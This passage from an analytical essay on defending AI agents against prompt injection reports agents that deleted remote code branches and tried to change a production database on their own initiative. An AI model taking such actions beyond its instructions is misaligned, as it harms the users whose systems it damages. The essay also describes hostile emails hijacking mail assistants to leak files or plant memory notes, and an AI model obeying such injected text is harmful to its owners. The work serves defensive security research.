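Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL on each agent, and zero with Multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with the protection than without it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about two-thirds fewer. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

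Most of the losses came from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can look up information it turns out to need partway through a task, while a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program already allows for. Stronger models seem better at planning for what they will need, but not consistently. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 8 percentage points but Fable 5's by about 20.

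The zeros warrant caution because the attacks came from a fixed list, and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-5.5 was far easier to hijack once attackers could revise their attempts. Multi-CaMeL should do much better against such attackers, because a reworded email still can't add steps to the program, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran the agents without any rules about where data may flow, so the results provide little evidence about attacks like the one on Bob's address. Untrusted text can still determine which of several planned steps an agent takes. If the plan is to alert a manager whenever an email is urgent, a stranger can trigger the alert. The current interpreter can also fail to track a value's origin when untrusted text affects the value only through a condition.

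### A thousand hostile emails

On the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 system card, single attack attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. If a mail assistant received 1,000 hostile emails, the benchmark's rates applied, and each successful attack caused one file leak, using Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol would reduce the expected number of leaks from 31 to 2.

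The chance of at least one leak falls much less. If the attacks are independent, the better model's chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000, or about 86%. Reducing that to 5% would require an attack success rate of about 0.005%, roughly one-fortieth of the rate for Opus 5.

The table shows both models with safeguards added. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands and are assumed to apply equally to malicious outgoing mail. Each cell gives the expected number of leaks by email and the chance of at least one.

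| Safeguard | Model with a 3.1% rate | Model with a 0.2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31; almost 100% | 2; 86% |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 27; almost 100% | 1.7; 82% |
| An automatic check that catches 89% | 3.4; 97% | 0.2; 20% |
| No permission to send | 0; 0% | 0; 0% |

The two middle rows are only illustrative, since a real reviewer could do much better or worse. The last row doesn't depend on any attack success rate, but it assumes that sending mail is the only way data can leave. Vercel's example of a leak through an automatically loaded image shows that a company has to check that assumption. An assistant that can't send mail can still be hijacked 31 times, or twice, and give its owner a misleading summary each time. Choosing the better model makes such hijackings rarer, and removing the permission limits the harm they can do.

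The least realistic assumption is that the attempts are independent. If an attacker sends the same email a thousand times, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the better model would have a 99.8% chance of no leaks and a 0.2% chance of a thousand leaks. The expected number is still two, but the company would face a small risk of a disaster instead of a probable minor leak.

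### Do people loosen the limits?

A company that feels safer with a stronger model may give its assistant more power. The expected loss from hostile emails is *n* × *p* × *L*, where *n* is the number of emails, *p* the attack success rate and *L* the average cost of a hijacking. Lowering *p* from 3.1% to 0.2% divides it by 15.5. If the company then lets the assistant pay invoices, and a hijacking becomes more than 15.5 times as costly, its expected loss per email is higher than before. Economists call this kind of response to added safety "risk compensation". In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, though later research has mostly found a smaller effect than he did.

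The usual reply is that strong models and external safeguards complement each other. The Multi-CaMeL results support this in one respect, since stronger models generally lost a smaller share of their usefulness when the protection was added. Safeguards also help when the model's judgement fails, and the model can handle situations that no rule covers.

But the formula also implies that a stronger model and the safeguards around it are partly substitutes. Taking away permission to send prevents 31 expected leaks with the weaker model and only two with the stronger one. If the restriction is equally inconvenient with both models, it is less worthwhile with the stronger one, and a company might sensibly drop it. That would be a mistake if the company had overestimated the model's robustness, for example by relying on results from a fixed list of attacks, or if even one leak would be unacceptable.

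No published study appears to measure whether deployers remove external limits after adopting a stronger model, and the existing evidence is less direct. Researchers could test this by telling some deployers that their model is highly robust and others that it isn't, then recording which permissions each group grants.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Two interviewees said they granted more permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models. These answers fit the idea that perceiving a tool as safe leads people to grant it wider permissions.

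However, even more respondents (82.2%) said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. External restrictions therefore also encourage people to be less careful, and a sandbox may displace careful approval at least as easily as a good model does. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, and people can trust a vendor without knowing whether its model resists injection.

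Usage records show a similar drift. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This seems to reflect experience more than model strength, though people who dislike automation may be more likely to quit before their 750th session. The same study found that the longest periods of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* explains that the increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause.

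The clearest case of displacement is Anthropic's change to approvals. By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, so a classifier now makes many decisions that users used to make. Anthropic justified the change by citing the classifier's results and the weakness of human review, not the robustness of the model doing the work.

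Auto mode was probably an improvement for people who had stopped reading the approval requests. It also ignores users' own rules when these are broad enough to let the agent run any code. For careful reviewers, though, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "arguably a regression". In an early test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, and the August post advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. So Anthropic replaced routine approvals but did not tell users to drop the other limits.

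Default settings are weaker evidence of people's reasons. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and McKerchar reports that Claude Code's is also opt-in and that no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM design. None of this shows that strong models displaced these safeguards. CaMeL may have gone unadopted because it reduces usefulness and, as McKerchar found, has no production-ready version. As OpenClaw's developers grew more confident in models during 2026, they tightened some limits and relaxed others.

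Other developers have kept approvals alongside current models. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can edit files in the user's project without approval, but by default they need it to write elsewhere or submit a workflow. The developers restricted writes outside the project partly because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

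*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper's explanation is that users would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session, so fatigue is a likelier cause than confidence in the model. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with it went well. In most of these cases, the danger need not have come from an attacker. Anthropic's incident log describes agents that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change a production database on their own initiative.

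McKerchar knows of no large, widely understood disaster that prompt injection has caused at a company, and says the best-known examples are still research demonstrations. This means few companies have had a painful reason to tighten their limits.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

In Irarrázaval's public challenge, over 6,000 emails failed to get any secrets out of Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier and came away less worried about it.

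The result is evidence that a strong model with a few lines of instructions can resist attacks from many people. If the 6,000 failed emails were independent attempts, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But one participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, and such attempts are far from independent. Counting each of the 2,000 participants as one attempt raises the upper bound to about 0.15%.

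Either limit applies only to attacks like these on an assistant like Fiu. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers who could see the agent's conversation succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the slightly older Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks. Fiu's attackers were at a much greater disadvantage. Its instructions named the file they wanted, and they got little feedback because Fiu was told not to reply to emails. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails in a conversation would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

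The trial measured only leaks, so it would not have counted an attack that planted a false fact in Fiu's memory. Fiu noted in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise, which shows that what strangers sent had already influenced what it would carry into later work. The note was harmless and probably made Fiu more careful.

Irarrázaval tested no weaker model and no stricter set of permissions, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from the model. It is also weak evidence that a stronger model displaces other safeguards, because Irarrázaval became considerably more optimistic but still wouldn't trust an agent "with arbitrary permissions". Someone who read only the headline result might draw a different conclusion.

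### The case for relying on the model

Limits built around a model protect people only if they are left on, and many prevent the work the agent was bought to do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because their agents were too constrained to be useful. If employees respond to a locked-down mail assistant by connecting their mailboxes to an unapproved one, the company may end up less secure than with a good model and fewer limits.

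Switching models can also reduce successful attacks more than adding a safeguard to a weaker model. In a test Anthropic commissioned for its August post, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review turned on. They succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards. The test left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. On these figures, though, a company that could either add automatic review to the weaker model or switch to the stronger one should have switched.

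The result supports choosing a strong model over some probabilistic safeguards. It doesn't show that the strong model can replace every limit, because neither option in that comparison was an enforced limit such as removing permission to send.

The hardest problem for outside limits is that some harmful actions look the same as permitted ones. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The mail assistant has permission to email colleagues, and a message asking one of them to open a link is ordinary. A rule about recipients will let it through, and CaMeL may too if the user had asked the assistant to pass on the day's important messages. Stopping it requires recognising that the link came from a stranger and that the user wouldn't want to recommend it.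 The company could require approval for every internal message that contains a link, but employees would soon approve them without reading them, so in practice the company would be relying on the model to detect the problem and, if it failed, on the colleague not to click.
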